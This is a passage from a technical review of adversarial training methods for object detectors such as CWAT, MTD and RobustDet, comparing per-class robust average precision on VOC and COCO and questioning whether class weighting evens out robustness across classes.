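Chen and colleagues take the COCO result as confirmation that class weights help when an image contains many classes. The result is consistent with this, but COCO also has four times as many classes as VOC, smaller objects and much lower clean scores. A more direct test, which Chen and colleagues don't report, would compare COCO images that contain one class with those that contain several. If their explanation is right, most of CWAT's lead should come from the images with several classes.

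All of the robust detectors are much less accurate on clean images than the standard detector. On COCO, CWAT has a clean mAP of 23.7%, about half the 45.1% of standard training, and it loses another 9.5 points under the classification attack.

Chen and colleagues also tested CWAT on VOC with a ResNet-50 backbone. CWAT raised mAP from 7.0% to 24.4% under $A_{cls}$ and from 1.6% to 25.0% under the class-wise attack. Under a single-step attack on the box-regression loss, the standard detector did slightly better, with 42.0% against 40.1% for CWAT. The experiment shows that CWAT works on more than one backbone, but it compares CWAT only with standard training, which any reasonable form of adversarial training would probably beat, with or without class weights.

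### Choosing the caps

Chen and colleagues tested the caps using TOAT on VOC. In the table, "2 / 6" means a cap of 2 on the classification loss and 6 on the box-regression loss.

| Caps | Clean | $A_{cls}$ | $A_{reg}$ | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 16.5 |
| 2 / 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 | 13.2 |
| 4 / 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 | 18.3 |
| 6 / 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 19.7 |
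| 8 / 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| 2 / 4 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 29.2 | 13.1 |
| 4 / 2 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 33.7 | 17.8 |
| 2 / 6 | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 14.6 |
| 6 / 2 | 46.7 | 20.4 | 31.6 | 17.5 |

No setting is best on every measure. Caps of 2 / 6 give the highest score under $A_{cls}$ and almost 10 points more than 6 / 6 on clean images, but do much worse under the class-wise attack. Chen and colleagues chose 6 / 6, which is best under the class-wise attack and close to the best under the localisation attack. They compared the settings on the same VOC test images they used for their main results, so the choice may favour their method a little.

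Raising both caps from 2 to 8 lowers the clean score from 53.5% to 34.3%, but removing them brings it back up to 46.9%. This is hard to explain, because very high caps should behave more and more like no caps. The drop around 8 may be real, but it could also be variation between runs, in which case many of the smaller differences in the table mean nothing.

TOAT caps the loss of a whole image, while OWAT and CWAT cap the loss of each box. A cap of 6 can have quite different effects in the two cases, but Chen and colleagues reused TOAT's cap for OWAT and CWAT without reporting a separate test for either. The table supports the idea that caps can matter, but doesn't show that 6 is a good value for CWAT.

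The row without caps also provides the comparison missing from the main results, since TOAT without caps is, by its formula, unweighted adversarial training. It scores 17.3% under $A_{cls}$, against 22.9% for OWAT and 22.4% for CWAT. If these runs are otherwise comparable, the whole improvement on VOC comes from capping each box, and averaging within classes adds nothing. An improvement of more than 5 points would also mean that many boxes reach the cap during training. But when Li and colleagues later retested these methods with a stronger attack, they found no significant advantage for CWAT over unweighted training on VOC, so the runs may well have differed in some other way.

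### Training cost

Chen and colleagues say that fast CWAT needs 2 backward passes per training step and MTD needs 23. Assuming that MTD uses PGD-10 for each of its two attacks, they count 20 passes for the attacks, two for deciding which perturbed image is more harmful, and one for updating the weights. On four graphics cards with 14 images each, fast CWAT was 3.19 times faster than MTD, much less than the 11.5-fold difference in backward passes.

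The count somewhat overstates the computation MTD needs. Choosing the more harmful image requires computing only the loss, so it needs no backward pass. Zhang and Wang's published algorithm also takes one step per attack, not ten. That version needs three backward passes, or five by Chen and colleagues' way of counting.

The speed comes from "free" training, not from the class weights. Free training works equally well for MTD, as the MTD-fast detectors in the tables show. If anything, the class weights add computation to the fast version, since CWAT as printed needs a second backward pass for its second loss.

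## How uneven robust average precision is across classes, and what it follows

The mAP scores that Chen and colleagues report can't show which classes adversarial training protects. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector (Supplementary Material)*, by Dong, Wei and Lin, lists AP for each of the 20 VOC classes for a standard SSD and an SSD trained with MTD. MTD gives no class extra weight, so its per-class scores show how large the gap between classes is when training doesn't try to close it.

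### Class scores of a detector trained with MTD

The rows below are sorted from highest to lowest AP under the classification attack. "Clean loss" is how many points lower the MTD detector scores than the standard one on clean images. "Kept" is the share of its clean AP that the MTD detector keeps under the attack. The object counts come from Everingham and Winn and cover only the 2007 images, which contain 31% of the objects in the usual training set.

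| Class | Objects (2007) | Standard SSD, clean | MTD, clean | Clean loss | MTD, $A_{cls}$ | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 248 | 78.9 | 58.8 | 20.1 | 51.6 | 88% |
| Bus | 229 | 83.7 | 61.5 | 22.2 | 51.3 | 83% |
| Aeroplane | 306 | 81.4 | 57.3 | 24.1 | 49.1 | 86% |
| Car | 1,250 | 85.4 | 71.2 | 14.2 | 47.6 | 67% |
| TV monitor | 324 | 75.3 | 50.4 | 24.9 | 42.3 | 84% |
| Person | 4,690 | 78.0 | 57.7 | 20.3 | 41.1 | 71% |
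| Train | 297 | 85.6 | 62.7 | 22.9 | 39.0 | 62% |
| Dining table | 215 | 79.4 | 47.7 | 31.7 | 38.8 | 81% |
| Horse | 362 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 19.3 | 37.9 | 57% |
| Cat | 376 | 87.5 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 75% |
| Bicycle | 353 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 19.0 | 34.8 | 52% |
| Dog | 510 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 35.1 | 29.1 | 59% |
| Motorbike | 339 | 84.2 | 62.4 | 21.8 | 28.9 | 46% |
| Bird | 486 | 75.3 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 64% |
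| Chair | 798 | 61.6 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 16.8 | 54% |
| Boat | 290 | 69.4 | 28.7 | 40.7 | 14.8 | 52% |
| Cow | 259 | 83.0 | 37.9 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 31% |
| Sheep | 257 | 75.5 | 32.5 | 43.0 | 10.9 | 34% |
| Bottle | 505 | 50.2 | 19.7 | 30.5 | 10.6 | 54% |
| Potted plant | 514 | 49.3 | 20.8 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 19% |

Under attack, AP for sofas is about 13 times AP for potted plants. Adversarial training also lowers AP on clean images almost as unevenly. The standard detector scores similarly on cows (83.0%) and cars (85.4%), but after adversarial training it scores 37.9% on cows and 71.2% on cars. Dong and colleagues name boats and bottles as the classes with the most serious clean losses. These two lose the largest share of their AP (59% and 61%), although cows and sheep lose more points.

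The usual measures of the class gap, calculated from the same class scores, come out as follows:

| Detector and images | mAP | Worst class | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD, clean | 77.0 | 49.3 | 38.2 | 11.0 |
| Standard SSD, $A_{cls}$ | 1.5 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| MTD, clean | 48.4 | 19.7 | 51.5 | 15.5 |
| MTD, $A_{cls}$ | 31.0 | 4.0 | 47.6 | 14.7 |
| MTD, $A_{reg}$ | 32.4 | 9.7 | 45.2 | 13.9 |

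The standard detector has the narrowest range under attack only because it fails on everything. Its best class, TV monitors, scores 9.1%.

For the MTD detector, most of the gap between classes is already there on clean images. Adversarial training raises the standard deviation of AP across classes from 11.0 to 15.5 before any attack, and the classification attack leaves it almost unchanged at 14.7. This is still bad for the weak classes, because mean AP drops by 17 points. If every class had lost the same share of its AP, the standard deviation would have fallen to about 10. Instead, cows, sheep and potted plants keep a third of their clean AP or less, while sofas, aeroplanes, TV monitors, buses and dining tables keep more than 80%.

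The localisation attack hurts much the same classes. The six classes with the lowest AP under $A_{cls}$ also have the lowest AP under $A_{reg}$, and class scores under the two attacks correlate at 0.91. Cats are the main exception, with an AP of 36.0% under the classification attack and 23.4% under the localisation attack.

All the scores under attack are probably too high, because Dong and colleagues used PGD-20 with a budget of 8 and the large steps of earlier work. Under smaller steps, the MTD detector that Li and colleagues trained had a mean of 19.6%, about a third below the 31.0% here, even though it was better on clean images. Li and colleagues give no class scores for that test. The score for potted plants can't fall much further, so a stronger attack might narrow the range between classes while making the detector worse overall.

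The mean of 31.0% is also slightly above Zhang and Wang's own 29.1%, so the class scores probably come from a different training run. The two-point difference is small next to gaps of more than 40 points between classes, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions from the order of sheep and bottles.

### What the class scores correlate with

Three obvious candidates for explaining these gaps are how often a class appears, how hard it is to detect without an attack, and how large its objects are. The dataset's documentation doesn't give object sizes by class, but it does give the number of objects and the number of images, and the ratio of the two is at least related to size. Combining these counts with the class scores gives the following correlations with AP under $A_{cls}$, using logarithms for the two counts:

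| Property of the class | Correlation with robust AP |
|---|---|
| Number of objects | 0.03 |
| Number of images | 0.31 |
| Objects per image containing the class | −0.62 |
| Clean AP of the standard SSD | 0.67 |
| Clean AP of the MTD detector itself | 0.86 |

With only 20 classes, chance alone can easily produce a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44, so the first two rows are compatible with no relationship.

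### Frequency

Chen and colleagues claim that their class-wise training, which shifts weight from numerous classes to rare ones, improves robustness "evenly" across classes. This shift should even out the scores if the numerous classes are the robust ones, but in the MTD detector they aren't. Chairs are the third most numerous class and score 16.8%. Bottles and potted plants score far lower than buses and sofas, despite being about twice as numerous.

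Buses, sofas, sheep and cows make an even cleaner comparison, because the 2007 images contain between 229 and 259 of each. Two of these classes score above 51% and the other two below 12%. People are by far the most numerous class but rank sixth in robust AP. Without them, the correlation between object count and robust AP becomes slightly negative, at −0.16.

The number of images a class appears in is a slightly better predictor, mostly because sheep and cows appear in the fewest (96 and 141 of the 2007 images). A herd counts as many examples, but the animals share a pasture, a distance and a time of day, so the detector may learn less from them than from the same number of animals in separate photographs. Chairs don't fit this explanation, because they appear in 445 images, more than any class except people and cars.

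Numerous classes may still dominate the attack. Object counts only roughly indicate how many boxes are matched in each image, and it also matters which classes share an image. If people draw most of the attack during training, the classes often photographed with people should be less robust. Motorbikes, bicycles and horses often have riders, and they keep only 46%, 52% and 57% of their AP, which is unusually low for classes that are easy to detect in clean images. But people also sit on sofas and at dining tables, and those two classes keep 88% and 81%. Counting how often each class appears with people would be a simple test of domination, and a better one than totals for the whole dataset.

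One study seems to support the idea that robustness follows class frequency. In *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Teli and Oh (2021) attacked a standard Faster R-CNN on five classes that matter for driving, using images from the COCO training set rather than a driving dataset. For each class, they computed one universal perturbation that lowers the detector's confidence in objects of that class. They used only images in which the detector had found at least one such object before the attack, so that its existing mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

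Detection was most robust for people as the allowed perturbations grew, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. This is close to their order of frequency in the COCO training set, where people appear in 64,115 images, cars in 12,251, trucks in 6,127, traffic lights in 4,139 and stop signs in 1,734.

There are several reasons to doubt that frequency produced this order:

- Five classes are very few, and the order isn't stable. When Teli and Oh ran the attack for longer instead of allowing larger perturbations, stop signs moved from last place to second on one of their two measures.
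- That measure counts the images in which the detector still finds at least one object. A crowd of ten people passes if one of them survives, but a lone stop sign has only one chance.
- The other measure counts the average number of objects the detector still finds per image, without dividing by how many it found before the attack. This again favours people and cars.

Teli and Oh don't report AP, which would have avoided both problems with the measures. Their detector also wasn't adversarially trained, so the ranking can't show which classes adversarial training protects.

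A larger study of ordinary image degradation provides evidence against class frequency as the explanation for uneven robustness. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which take class names as text input, on blurred, distorted and pixelated images. They define robustness as the share of clean accuracy that remains. Under pixelation, the correlation between a class's robustness and its frequency was about 0.02 on COCO, and about the same on ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller detection datasets. The detectors were also about as robust on LVIS as on COCO, although LVIS adds labels for many rare classes to the same images.

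These results measure robustness to noise such as pixelation, which, unlike an attack, isn't chosen to harm the detector. The detectors also had no adversarial training, so there was no training attack that a common class could dominate. Pathak and colleagues plot their COCO class scores for GLIP-T, a detector that had not been fine-tuned on COCO. A class's frequency in COCO may therefore differ from its frequency in the detector's training data, which weakens even the evidence about noise.

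### Difficulty on clean images

Classes on which the standard SSD scores low tend to score low after adversarial training too. The correlation of 0.67 comes largely from bottles, potted plants and chairs, which have by far the lowest clean scores. Without these three it falls to 0.37, too weak to distinguish from chance with the remaining 17 classes. The standard detector's clean score doesn't help predict robustness on cows, for example. That detector scores 83.0% on cows and 83.7% on buses, but under attack the MTD detector scores 11.9% on cows and 51.3% on buses.

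The MTD detector's own clean scores are a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.86. Some of this correlation is expected, because a detector that misses most bottles on clean images can hardly find them under attack. But the two correlations together suggest that much of the gap arises during adversarial training. Cows and sheep, for example, are reasonably easy for an ordinary SSD to detect but hard for a robust one.

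It's less clear why training does this to some classes and not others. Dong and colleagues attribute the general drop in accuracy on clean images to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. They tested this by training an MTD-trained detector for five more steps on one batch of images and measuring how its loss changed on another batch, and they repeated the test 3,000 times. Further training on attacked images raised the loss on most clean images, and training on clean images raised the loss on most attacked ones. Training on clean images lowered the loss on other clean images, as expected.

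They report these changes for whole images, not for each class. The conflict can explain why clean AP falls, but not why it falls three times as much for cows as for cars.

VOC's six animal classes lose an average of 36.8 points of clean AP, compared with 23.6 for its seven vehicle classes and 27.7 for its six indoor classes. Sheep, cows and dogs resemble one another more than a bus resembles a bicycle, so a detector that has lost some fine detail in becoming robust might mix them up. Horses don't fit this explanation, because they lose only 19.3 points. Neither do boats, which lose 40.7 points without looking much like any other VOC class.

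Li and colleagues provide some evidence against confusion between classes as the main problem, at least on COCO. They sorted the errors of three adversarially trained detectors by type, with and without an attack. In all three, the attack mainly made the detector miss objects or report objects where there was only background. Confusion between similar classes was a smaller part of the damage. But they pooled all classes, so there could still be a good deal of confusion among animals. A table of which classes the MTD detector mistakes for which would answer this for VOC, but Dong and colleagues don't include one.

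### Object size

Object size has the most direct support from adversarially trained detectors, although the scores are for objects grouped by size, not by class. Li and colleagues report COCO results separately for small objects (up to about 32 × 32 pixels) and large ones (above about 96 × 96). They tested three different designs: the two-stage Faster R-CNN; FCOS, which has one stage and no default boxes; and the transformer-based DN-DETR. All three used a ResNet-50 backbone already adversarially trained as a classifier. The attack budget was 4, and AP is the stricter COCO average.

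| Detector | Small, clean | Small, $A_{cls}$ | Kept | Large, clean | Large, $A_{cls}$ | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 | 5.6 | 37% | 40.7 | 22.2 | 55% |
| FCOS | 16.4 | 6.4 | 39% | 40.8 | 22.4 | 55% |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 | 5.3 | 42% | 49.6 | 26.7 | 54% |

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size depends on clean accuracy at that size. The order of the detectors fits this, since DN-DETR is the worst of the three on small objects and the best on large ones, both with and without an attack. But clean accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because small objects also lose a larger share of their AP under attack. For Faster R-CNN, AP on large objects is 2.7 times AP on small ones without an attack and 4.0 times with one.

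A better backbone raises robust AP more on large objects than on small ones, at least in absolute points. Replacing ResNet-50 with the newer ConvNeXt-T, both adversarially pre-trained, raised AP under $A_{cls}$ by 6.1 to 6.6 points on large objects but only about 2 on small ones. Gains in robust mAP could therefore leave classes of small objects further behind.

These scores can't separate the effect of object size from the effect of class, because small objects in COCO come largely from different classes than large ones, and a class may be hard for reasons other than its size. The stricter average also penalises small objects more, since a box that is off by four pixels still fits a bus well but barely fits a distant bottle.

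On VOC, the best available stand-in for object size is the number of objects per image. Classes that come in groups probably appear smaller, because several objects share the same frame. By this measure, sheep (2.7 per image), potted plants (2.1), bottles (2.1) and cows (1.8) look small, while sofas, dining tables, trains and buses (1.1 to 1.2) look large. This matches most of the ranking under attack, including the positions of cows and sheep, which clean difficulty doesn't explain. People are the clearest exception, with 2.3 per image and a robust AP of 41.1%. They also have by far the most training examples, which may make up for the crowding.

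The direction of this correlation is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the domination argument. If having many objects in each training image protected a class, sheep should be among the most robust classes, but they are not. Any such protection must be smaller than the effect of whatever makes crowded objects hard to defend.

Pathak and colleagues found something similar for noise. Under pixelation, the correlation between a class's robustness and the mean size of its objects was 0.52 on COCO and 0.45 on ODinW-13. Their detectors were very robust when an image contained one object and less robust when it contained more than three, and robustness levelled off at around ten. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference. This suggests that crowding reduces robustness mainly because crowded objects are small or numerous, not because they hide one another.

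But pixelation is bound to favour large objects, because it shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, which removes fine detail. At the second-highest severity, the image shrinks to a sixteenth of its width, so an object 32 pixels wide becomes two pixels wide. An adversarial perturbation removes no detail and can change every pixel by the same small amount, whatever the size of the object. The correlation under attack may therefore be weaker than 0.5 or have a different cause.

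A class's robustness can depend heavily on the kind of disturbance. Pathak and colleagues found stop signs among the COCO classes that best withstand pixelation, but Teli and Oh rank them last of five classes as the allowed perturbation grows. They also rank trucks, which are usually large, below traffic lights, which are usually small. The two studies used different detectors and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a class ranking found under noise is a poor guide to the ranking under attack.

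### Missing class scores on COCO

COCO would be much better for testing these explanations. It has 80 classes instead of 20, its annotations can be used to calculate the size of every object, and its most common class appears more than a thousand times as often as its least common. With 80 classes, a correlation of about 0.22 would be unlikely to arise by chance, and one could estimate the effects of frequency and size together instead of separately.

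Li and colleagues break down their recent COCO results by object size but not by class. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that tests 61 detectors under attacks and image corruptions, likewise lists overall mAP and mAP for small, medium and large objects as its COCO measures. Reporting only an average across classes is common on smaller datasets too. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) retrained SSD with MTD on VOC and tested other versions of SSD on KITTI, a driving dataset with only three classes (cars, cyclists and pedestrians). Their main results give only the mean across classes for each dataset.

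None of these three papers gives robust AP for each of the 80 COCO classes in its main results. Li and colleagues have published their code and trained detectors, and the standard COCO evaluation calculates AP for each class before averaging, so rerunning the attack and saving the class scores would provide the missing numbers.

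## Whether class weighting closes the gaps

For VOC, Chen and colleagues list AP for all 20 classes under three attacks to support their claim that CWAT, which uses class weights, improves robustness "evenly" compared with previous defence methods. But they list these scores for only three detectors: one without a defence, one trained with OWAT and one trained with CWAT. They omit MTD and unweighted adversarial training, so the scores can't confirm the claim as stated.

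The class scores of the MTD detector that Dong and colleagues tested are a poor substitute. Sofas are its best class under attack, at 51.6%, while the OWAT and CWAT detectors score about 16% on them. Such a large difference probably comes more from how each group built and attacked its detector than from the training method.

The fair comparison is between OWAT and CWAT, which differ only in the averaging within classes. If class weights even out robustness, the gaps between classes should be smaller with CWAT than with OWAT.

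### OWAT and CWAT class by class

The table gives AP in per cent under two of the three attacks. MTD trains on the MTD attack, and CWAT trains on the class-wise attack. The classes are listed from most to least robust for OWAT under the MTD attack.

| Class | OWAT, MTD attack | CWAT, MTD attack | Change | OWAT, class-wise attack | CWAT, class-wise attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40.9 | 41.1 | +0.2 | 42.5 | 43.5 | +1.0 |
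| Aeroplane | 38.3 | 35.4 | −2.9 | 36.5 | 35.3 | −1.2 |
| Horse | 36.9 | 33.6 | −3.3 | 27.7 | 28.4 | +0.7 |
| Bicycle | 35.4 | 33.4 | −2.0 | 35.7 | 33.8 | −1.9 |
| Dining table | 31.7 | 28.8 | −2.9 | 22.0 | 20.7 | −1.3 |
| Motorbike | 31.7 | 30.1 | −1.6 | 27.7 | 26.5 | −1.2 |
| Person | 31.7 | 31.4 | −0.3 | 31.1 | 31.6 | +0.5 |
| Train | 31.5 | 25.1 | −6.4 | 25.9 | 24.8 | −1.1 |
| Bus | 29.2 | 29.8 | +0.6 | 27.8 | 26.6 | −1.2 |
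| TV monitor | 24.9 | 25.3 | +0.4 | 24.1 | 23.5 | −0.6 |
| Boat | 18.6 | 16.5 | −2.1 | 12.6 | 11.6 | −1.0 |
| Sofa | 15.5 | 15.6 | +0.1 | 13.4 | 14.2 | +0.8 |
| Cat | 14.8 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 | −1.3 |
| Sheep | 14.4 | 17.3 | +2.9 | 16.1 | 14.9 | −1.2 |
| Bird | 11.8 | 10.6 | −1.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 | +0.8 |
| Bottle | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 | +0.1 |
| Potted plant | 9.9 | 9.6 | −0.3 | 9.5 | 9.4 | −0.1 |
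| Chair | 9.5 | 10.9 | +1.4 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Dog | 8.0 | 11.6 | +3.6 | 7.1 | 9.3 | +2.2 |
| Cow | 5.4 | 8.9 | +3.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 | −2.5 |

The table below gives the spread of these scores, which Chen and colleagues don't calculate. The third attack is the object-wise attack, which OWAT trains on. Each cell gives OWAT first and CWAT second.

| Attack | mAP | Worst class (cow) | Range | Standard deviation |
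|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTD attack | 22.5 → 22.0 | 5.4 → 8.9 | 35.5 → 32.2 | 11.5 → 10.2 |
| Object-wise attack | 22.9 → 22.4 | 5.0 → 6.9 | 37.3 → 36.0 | 11.7 → 10.7 |
| Class-wise attack | 20.3 → 19.9 | 5.8 → 3.3 | 36.7 → 40.2 | 10.8 → 10.8 |

The gaps shrink a little under the first two attacks. Under the class-wise attack, the standard deviation stays the same, the range grows and the worst class gets worse. This is surprising because CWAT has trained on the class-wise attack and OWAT hasn't. An attacker who wanted the detector to miss cows could use the most effective attack against each detector, lowering AP on cows to 5.0% for the one trained with OWAT and 3.3% for the one trained with CWAT.

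The order of the classes hardly changes, even where the gaps shrink. The same ten classes score above 20% for both detectors under all three attacks, and the other ten always score below 19%. Under the MTD attack, the ten stronger classes lose 1.8 points on average and the ten weaker ones gain 0.8.

The gap between classes therefore narrows under the MTD attack because weaker classes gain and stronger ones lose. Cows, dogs and sheep gain about 3 points each, while trains lose 6.4 and horses 3.3. If only cows, dogs and sheep had changed, the standard deviation would have fallen from 11.5 to 10.9. The rest of the fall, to 10.2, comes mostly from losses on the stronger classes.

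### Could this be chance?

Chen and colleagues give one score per setting, so their results don't directly show how much a class score varies between training runs. Under the MTD attack, stronger classes tend to lose more, which is some sign of a real effect. The change in a class's score from OWAT to CWAT has a correlation of −0.56 with its average score over the two detectors. With 20 independent classes, a correlation that strong would be unusual by chance. But the classes may not be independent. Cows, dogs and sheep look alike, so a training run that happens to do well on one could easily do well on all three.

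The gains also don't go to the classes that should benefit. The class-wise attack lowers the OWAT detector's AP by almost 10 points more than the object-wise attack does on dining tables and horses, and by about 6 points more on trains and cats. CWAT trains against this harsher attack, so it should improve those four classes in particular. But all four lose AP under the MTD attack, and only horses gain under the class-wise attack, by 0.7 points.

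The scoring method may also exaggerate small changes in the weakest classes. The official VOC 2007 rules approximate the area under the precision-recall curve by averaging precision at 11 levels of recall, from 0% to 100%. If the detector's most confident "cow" box is correct, the cow class scores at least 1/11, or 9.1%, even if the detector finds no other cow. Chen and colleagues don't say that they used this method, but their undefended detector's scores suggest it. Three of its 60 class scores are 9.1% or 9.2%, and all the others are 3.7% or lower.

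If they did use it, the rise on cows from 5.4% to 8.9% could depend on a few boxes near the top of the list. Scores of about 10% on bottles, potted plants and chairs could also mean the detector finds very few of them under attack. These classes have little room to fall further, so the standard deviation would understate the difference in practical usefulness.

### Why the class-wise attack does less harm to cars

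The class-wise attack is the strongest of the three on average, but not for cars. The OWAT detector scores 42.3% on cars under the object-wise attack and 42.5% under the class-wise attack. Without a defence, the scores are 1.0% and 9.2%, although the 9.2% is again suspiciously close to 1/11.

Chen and colleagues found that their attacks work less well on some classes, such as bicycles and cars. They say this is because these classes mostly appear as large objects, and SSD's limitations with large objects can make an attack fail. The other class scores don't support this explanation. Trains, buses, sofas and dining tables are usually large too, but for the OWAT detector the class-wise attack lowers their AP by 4 to 10 points more than the object-wise attack does.

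A simpler explanation is that the class-wise attack gives each car less weight. If an image shows four cars and a dog, the cars together count only as much as the dog, so the attack targets them less strongly. Sheep and cows also often appear in groups, and the OWAT detector scores slightly higher on both under the class-wise attack. For people, the two attacks are almost equally harmful. Across all 20 classes, the more objects a class has per image in the 2007 data, the less extra harm the class-wise attack does, with a correlation of about 0.6 for both detectors.

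Part of this correlation may come from the scoring floor, because bottles, potted plants and chairs also appear in groups and can't lose much more AP. Cars, people and sheep are well above the floor, so the floor can't explain their scores. The weights also depend on the number of matched boxes, which Chen and colleagues don't report by class.

If this explanation is right, the weights shift the attack's damage from crowded classes to the others, as intended. But on VOC there is little sign that training on this attack protects those other classes.

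### Testing with smaller steps

Chen and colleagues tested all their detectors against attacks with large steps. Li and colleagues retrained detectors with the same methods and attacked them with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. These smaller steps do more damage and can reveal a defence that works only against large ones.

The clearest example is AARD, which Dong and colleagues call RobustDet. RobustDet has several versions of each filter and mixes them differently for each image, rather than using one fixed set. A small separate network, the discriminator, takes the image as input and sets the proportions. Dong and colleagues train it to set similar proportions for two attacked images and different ones for a clean image and an attacked one. The detector can then use different mixtures for clean and attacked images, which is meant to avoid the usual loss of accuracy on clean images.

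RobustDet scored 75.4% on clean images, close to an ordinary SSD. But with the smaller steps, its score fell from 41.5% to 0.7% under the classification attack, from 45.2% to 3.9% under the localisation attack and from 42.4% to 1.0% under the class-wise attack. An SSD with no defence scored slightly higher than RobustDet in all three tests.

Li and colleagues found that the discriminator works only against large perturbations and that several small updates easily get past it. The detector presumably keeps using the filters meant for clean images, which would explain why it does no better than an undefended detector.

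RobustDet's filters may still give some protection if trained differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built them into a Faster R-CNN for BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. Under a 40-step attack with a budget of 16, this detector had an mAP of 6.2%, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary version. But on clean images its mAP was only 19.8%, compared with 30.2% for the ordinary version, so it lost the main advantage Dong and colleagues claimed for their design.

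CWAT has no component that an attacker can bypass in this way, and it holds up much better. It scores 21.0% under the classification attack in the retest, not far below the 22.4% that Chen and colleagues reported for their own detector.

### CWAT against unweighted training

Li and colleagues also trained detectors without any weighting, a comparison missing from the 2021 class scores. They used VOC, with SSD at the usual 300 × 300 pixels and the two-stage Faster R-CNN at 1000 × 600. The scores are mAP in per cent. A "robust backbone" is one that had already gone through adversarial training as an image classifier.

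| Detector | Training | Clean | $A_{cls}$ | $A_{reg}$ | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Unweighted | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD | MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| SSD | CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Unweighted | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| SSD, robust backbone | Unweighted | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 24.7 |
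| SSD, robust backbone | MTD | 58.3 | 25.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| SSD, robust backbone | CWAT | 57.4 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 26.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, robust backbone | Unweighted | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, robust backbone | MTD | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, robust backbone | CWAT | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |

With ordinary backbones, CWAT beats unweighted training under the classification attack by 0.3 points on SSD and 0.1 on Faster R-CNN. Under the class-wise attack, where it should have the biggest advantage, it matches unweighted training on SSD and scores a point lower on Faster R-CNN.

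Chen and colleagues presented CWAT as an improvement on MTD, and it beats MTD in all four comparisons here under the classification attack. Unweighted training also beats MTD in all four, though by only 0.1 points on SSD with a robust backbone, so CWAT's lead over MTD is weak evidence for class weights.

CWAT is clearly ahead only on SSD with a robust backbone, where it leads by 2.5 points under the classification attack and 1.4 under the class-wise attack. (The paper's text gives CWAT's score there as 27.2%, but the improvement it reports matches the 27.7% in the table.) The lead on SSD could be a real benefit that appears only on some detectors, or it could be a lucky run, since Li and colleagues also report one score per setting. CWAT's average lead across both detectors, both kinds of backbone and all three attacks is about a quarter of a point. On clean images it is behind in all four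 comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

Li and colleagues may also have tested only part of CWAT. Their formula for the class-wise loss has class weights but no caps, and they didn't test OWAT. If they left out the caps, their comparison measures only the effect of the weights, and the 2021 results suggested that any benefit on VOC comes from the caps. A fair test of the caps would compare OWAT with unweighted training under the stronger attack.

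### What a robust backbone changes

With unweighted training, a robust backbone raises Faster R-CNN's score under the classification attack from 19.0% to 32.2%. Choosing among CWAT, MTD and unweighted training makes much less difference. For SSD the gain is smaller, from 20.7% to 25.2%, and part of it may come from a change of network, since Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the robust backbone and SSD usually has a VGG-16.

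The 13-point gain also reflects other changes to the training, so Li and colleagues varied these separately on Faster R-CNN. With the original optimiser and learning rate, switching to a robust backbone alone raised the score from 19.0% to 29.0%. With the newer AdamW optimiser, the robust backbone gave only 21.2% at the full learning rate but 32.2% at a tenth of it, probably because large updates overwrite what the backbone has learned. Freezing the backbone completely still gave 30.0%. With an ordinary backbone, the score levelled off well below these scores even with ten times as much adversarial training on detection.

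Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers of a network, so it's best to suppress it early. They tested this on an image classifier by splitting it roughly in half and adversarially training one half while freezing the other. Training the early half gave 38.6% accuracy under attack, and training the late half gave 9.9%.

Later work also uses robust backbones. *PBCAT* (2025), which defends detectors against adversarial patches, says that successful adversarial training of detectors requires them. *FROD* (2023) starts from adversarially trained classifiers, and its comparison of clean and robust mAP on VOC includes the earlier methods CWAT and MTD.

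This leaves less for class weights in the detector's attack to improve. If a frozen backbone gives 30.0%, most of the robustness comes from training on single-label images, where one class can't dominate others in the same image. That might be why CWAT and unweighted training tie on Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone, but it doesn't explain why CWAT's largest lead is on SSD with a robust backbone.

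A robust backbone doesn't seem to even out robustness either, at least between object sizes. When Li and colleagues tried one in three detectors on COCO, it raised mAP under the classification attack by 7 to 9 points at a budget of 4. On the stricter COCO average, large objects gained 6.7 to 9.6 points and small ones only about 1.5. Large objects already scored 3.2 to 4.4 times as high as small ones under attack on this measure, and the robust backbone raised that ratio to between 3.5 and 5.0.

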